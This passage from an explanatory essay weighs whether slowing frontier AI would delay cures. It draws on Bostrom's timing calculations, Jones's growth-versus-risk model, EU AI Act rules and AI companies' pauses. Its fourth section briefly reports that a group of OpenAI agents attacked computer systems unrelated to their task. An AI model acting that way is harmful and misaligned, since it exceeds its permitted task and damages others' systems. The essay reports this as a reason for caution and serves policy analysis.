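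Some plans for sharing AI's wealth would not reach the extremely poor. In 2021 Altman proposed a fund that would tax large American companies and privately held land, and pay every adult citizen of the United States. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a broader plan, the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. If a company's profits reached 2.5% of world output and it gave away a fifth of the profits above 1%, the donation would equal 0.3% of world output, about the estimated cost of the transfers.

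No company has ever earned profits on that scale, and one that did might be powerful enough to break its promise. Private giving could begin sooner. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But a fund earning 4% a year after inflation would need about $8 trillion to pay out $318 billion every year, so governments would probably have to provide most of the money.

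The money would also have to reach people in countries at war, where poverty is hardest to end. A phone payment can bypass a blocked road or a corrupt official, but it helps little when the network is down or the market has no food.

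## Would slowing AI development delay these benefits?

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. He still expected AI to cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. But AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed that the pace should be slower, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

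Primack and Rychlewski reported that, within days, advocates of AI replied that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines. The Townhall column *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) warned of missed insights and late diagnoses. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argued that a pause might mean never building superintelligent AI, and that this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

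### The argument that delay costs lives

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people die each year of causes that AI could remove.
2. The pace of AI progress determines when the cures arrive.
3. Each year of delay in AI therefore costs that many lives.

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or 62 million a year, mostly from age-related and other medical conditions. If AI could eventually prevent half of these deaths, the argument is that a one-year delay would lead to 31 million more deaths. But this figure is only right if nothing else would have held up the cures in the meantime.

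### When a delay in AI delays a cure

The critical path of a project is its longest chain of dependent steps. A delay on this chain delays the finish, while a delay elsewhere may not matter.

Suppose AI will design a drug in 2028, but clinics will have no room to test it until 2031. The design then has three years of slack. If AI arrives a year late, the design is ready in 2029 and the trial still starts in 2031, so the drug reaches patients no later. If AI is d years late and the slack is s years, the drug is delayed by d − s years when d is greater than s, and isn't delayed otherwise. A four-year delay in AI would therefore delay this drug by one year.

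Now suppose clinics also need AI to make room for the trial, for example by finding endpoints that can be measured sooner or running trials with fewer patients. If this takes three years after AI arrives, AI arriving in 2028 means the trial starts in 2031, and AI arriving in 2029 means it starts in 2032. Patients then wait a full year longer because of the one-year delay in AI.

Slowing AI development can delay a new drug even if the drug's trial takes years. If a five-year trial can begin as soon as AI has designed the drug, a design that is a year late reaches patients a year late. Some or all of that delay is avoided only if the trial would have had to wait for something else anyway.

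Clinics might also have a permanent queue, in which every drug waits three years. A drug that joins a year late then reaches patients a year late, but clinics test another drug in its place, so the loss is the difference in benefit between the two. If clinics can test 50 candidates a year, and AI would raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, a one-year delay means four fewer successful drugs.

Slowing AI development would probably not delay medical benefits much in the next few years. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI will help with statistics and regulatory writing but not with enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of sites. Even Bostrom, who mostly favours speed, thinks AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because treatments have to pass trials and then reach people around the world. Amodei expects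 AI to get around many of these obstacles eventually, and a delay now would postpone that. A one-year slowdown might therefore make almost no difference to patients in 2030 but leave medical progress nearly a year behind in 2040.

### Weighing delay against catastrophe

Most supporters of a slowdown accept that it could delay AI's benefits, but they think the delay is worth it to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone or causes some other catastrophe.

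In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered what humanity would lose by delaying space settlement. He gave every possible future person the same weight as someone alive today. Nearby galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay would mean about 100 trillion fewer lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small part of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. If people could live there for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay that long.

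In 2026 Bostrom reached a very different answer by counting only people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

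(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much life AI would add. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligent AI (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400, or 0.07%), and p₀ the risk of catastrophe today. If safety research reduces that risk by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). The wait that gives people the most years of life is

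t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

or zero if the result is negative. The table shows some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
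| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people would go ahead after 9.4 years with a risk of about 19%. Old and ill people gain more from speed, while young people can wait longer. Bostrom suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He does not treat this as a policy recommendation.

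His calculation assumes that death rates fall as soon as AI succeeds. Adding ten years for trials and delivery only lowers the 97% threshold to about 96%. It matters much more whether clinics would be ready to test the new treatments. If they could not start for three years anyway, delaying AI by those three years would cause no extra deaths, and safety researchers could use the time.

The constant death rate also makes short waits look deadlier than they are. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today will not die until they are much older. With the real rate of about 0.75%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to roughly ten years.

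In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption. Jones estimates that it is worth about six times annual consumption today, and this ratio rises as people get richer.

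How long people should use AI depends on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

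In Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma*, a larger risk is worth taking if AI cures diseases, because AI then saves lives as well as making people richer. But the yearly risk in the main example never falls. Houlden (2024) extended the model so that safety can improve during a pause. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that pausing was best under some assumptions.

### Future generations and the value of waiting

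Bostrom's two papers give such different answers mainly because only the earlier one counts future generations. Most people probably hold a view in between. They care about their grandchildren and want humanity to continue, but few would give up a cure for people who might live in a million years. Bostrom accepts that his 2026 calculation leaves out important considerations. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the 2026 paper as a case for speeding up AI, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

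A simpler calculation suggests that waiting can be worthwhile even if we count only people alive today. A one-year delay would lose at most 62 million lives, about 0.75% of the world's population. It would therefore save more lives than it loses if a year of safety work reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. If an extra year reduced a 10% risk to 9%, it would save 82 million lives on average. If it reduced the risk only to 9.5%, it would save 41 million, which is fewer than 62 million but more than the 31 million the delay would lose if AI could prevent only half of all deaths.

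Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has measured how much safer a year of research makes AI. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. He now believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Waiting could also increase the risk. Bostrom warns that a pause might move the work to less careful countries or to the military. Better chips could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ended.

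People disagree about whether AI development would ever resume after a pause. wolajacy expects that investors would lose interest and AI research would go into a long decline. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely because people would not forget about something so valuable. The history of nuclear power gives some support to both views, since reactor construction nearly stopped in the United States for decades but continued in other countries.

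### Rules on frontier models and rules on medical AI

A law that limits the training of frontier models might delay a future system that could find new cures, while a law that limits how hospitals use AI can keep doctors from using a tool that already works. The Townhall column is more persuasive about rules on hospital use, because most of its examples are existing medical tools, which would remain in use if frontier training slowed. Its author also worries that alarm about frontier AI could frighten patients, hospitals and investors away from these tools, which could happen even without a new law.

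The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sell high-risk systems have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

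The postponement might bring some medical tools to patients sooner because their makers have less paperwork for now, although the makers must still follow medical device rules. It does not change the pace of frontier model training. The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so the high-risk duties should not delay a system made only to search for new drugs.

### What AI companies have delayed

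In January 2026 Amodei wanted governments to pass only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, but by November he was asking for much more. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he proposed letting regulators block the training or release of models whose safeguards do not match their abilities. He also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how people build and govern the technology, so it is not fixed.

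The companies' own delays have been much shorter than the waits in most of Bostrom's examples:

- OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks. In September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express.
- Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.
- Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
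- For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check the six-week delay, and that Anthropic released new models in September and November anyway.

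It is very hard to believe that Anthropic's six-week postponement would cause about seven million deaths, as it would if every day of delay caused 170,000. Other companies are still training models, scientists can keep using the ones already on sale, and new drugs would still have to wait for trials.

### Benefits that need only existing or narrow AI

Many benefits do not depend on the next frontier model. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, Townhall reports. In September the agency authorised another, Queen of Hearts, which reads electrical recordings of the heart and is designed to recognise heart attacks that the usual criteria miss. Google's AlphaGenome, which is free for academic research, predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. About nine billion single-letter changes to the human genome are possible, far too many to test in a laboratory.

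AlphaFold and the AI used in the Swedish mammography trial and Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts are narrow systems. Today's general-purpose models can already tutor pupils, check a clinician's treatment plan and draft trial documents. Companies could improve all of these tools during a slowdown, and wider use of them might help more people in the next few years than a more capable model would.

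A long slowdown would matter most for goals that existing AI seems unlikely to reach, such as finding the causes of poorly understood diseases, slowing ageing or automating most laboratory research. Researchers could start now on collecting better data on human cells, testing possible markers of ageing and expanding trial capacity, so that fewer obstacles remain when more capable AI arrives. This would bring cures forward, but it would also make a short delay in AI more likely to hold them up, because other obstacles would no longer delay them as much.
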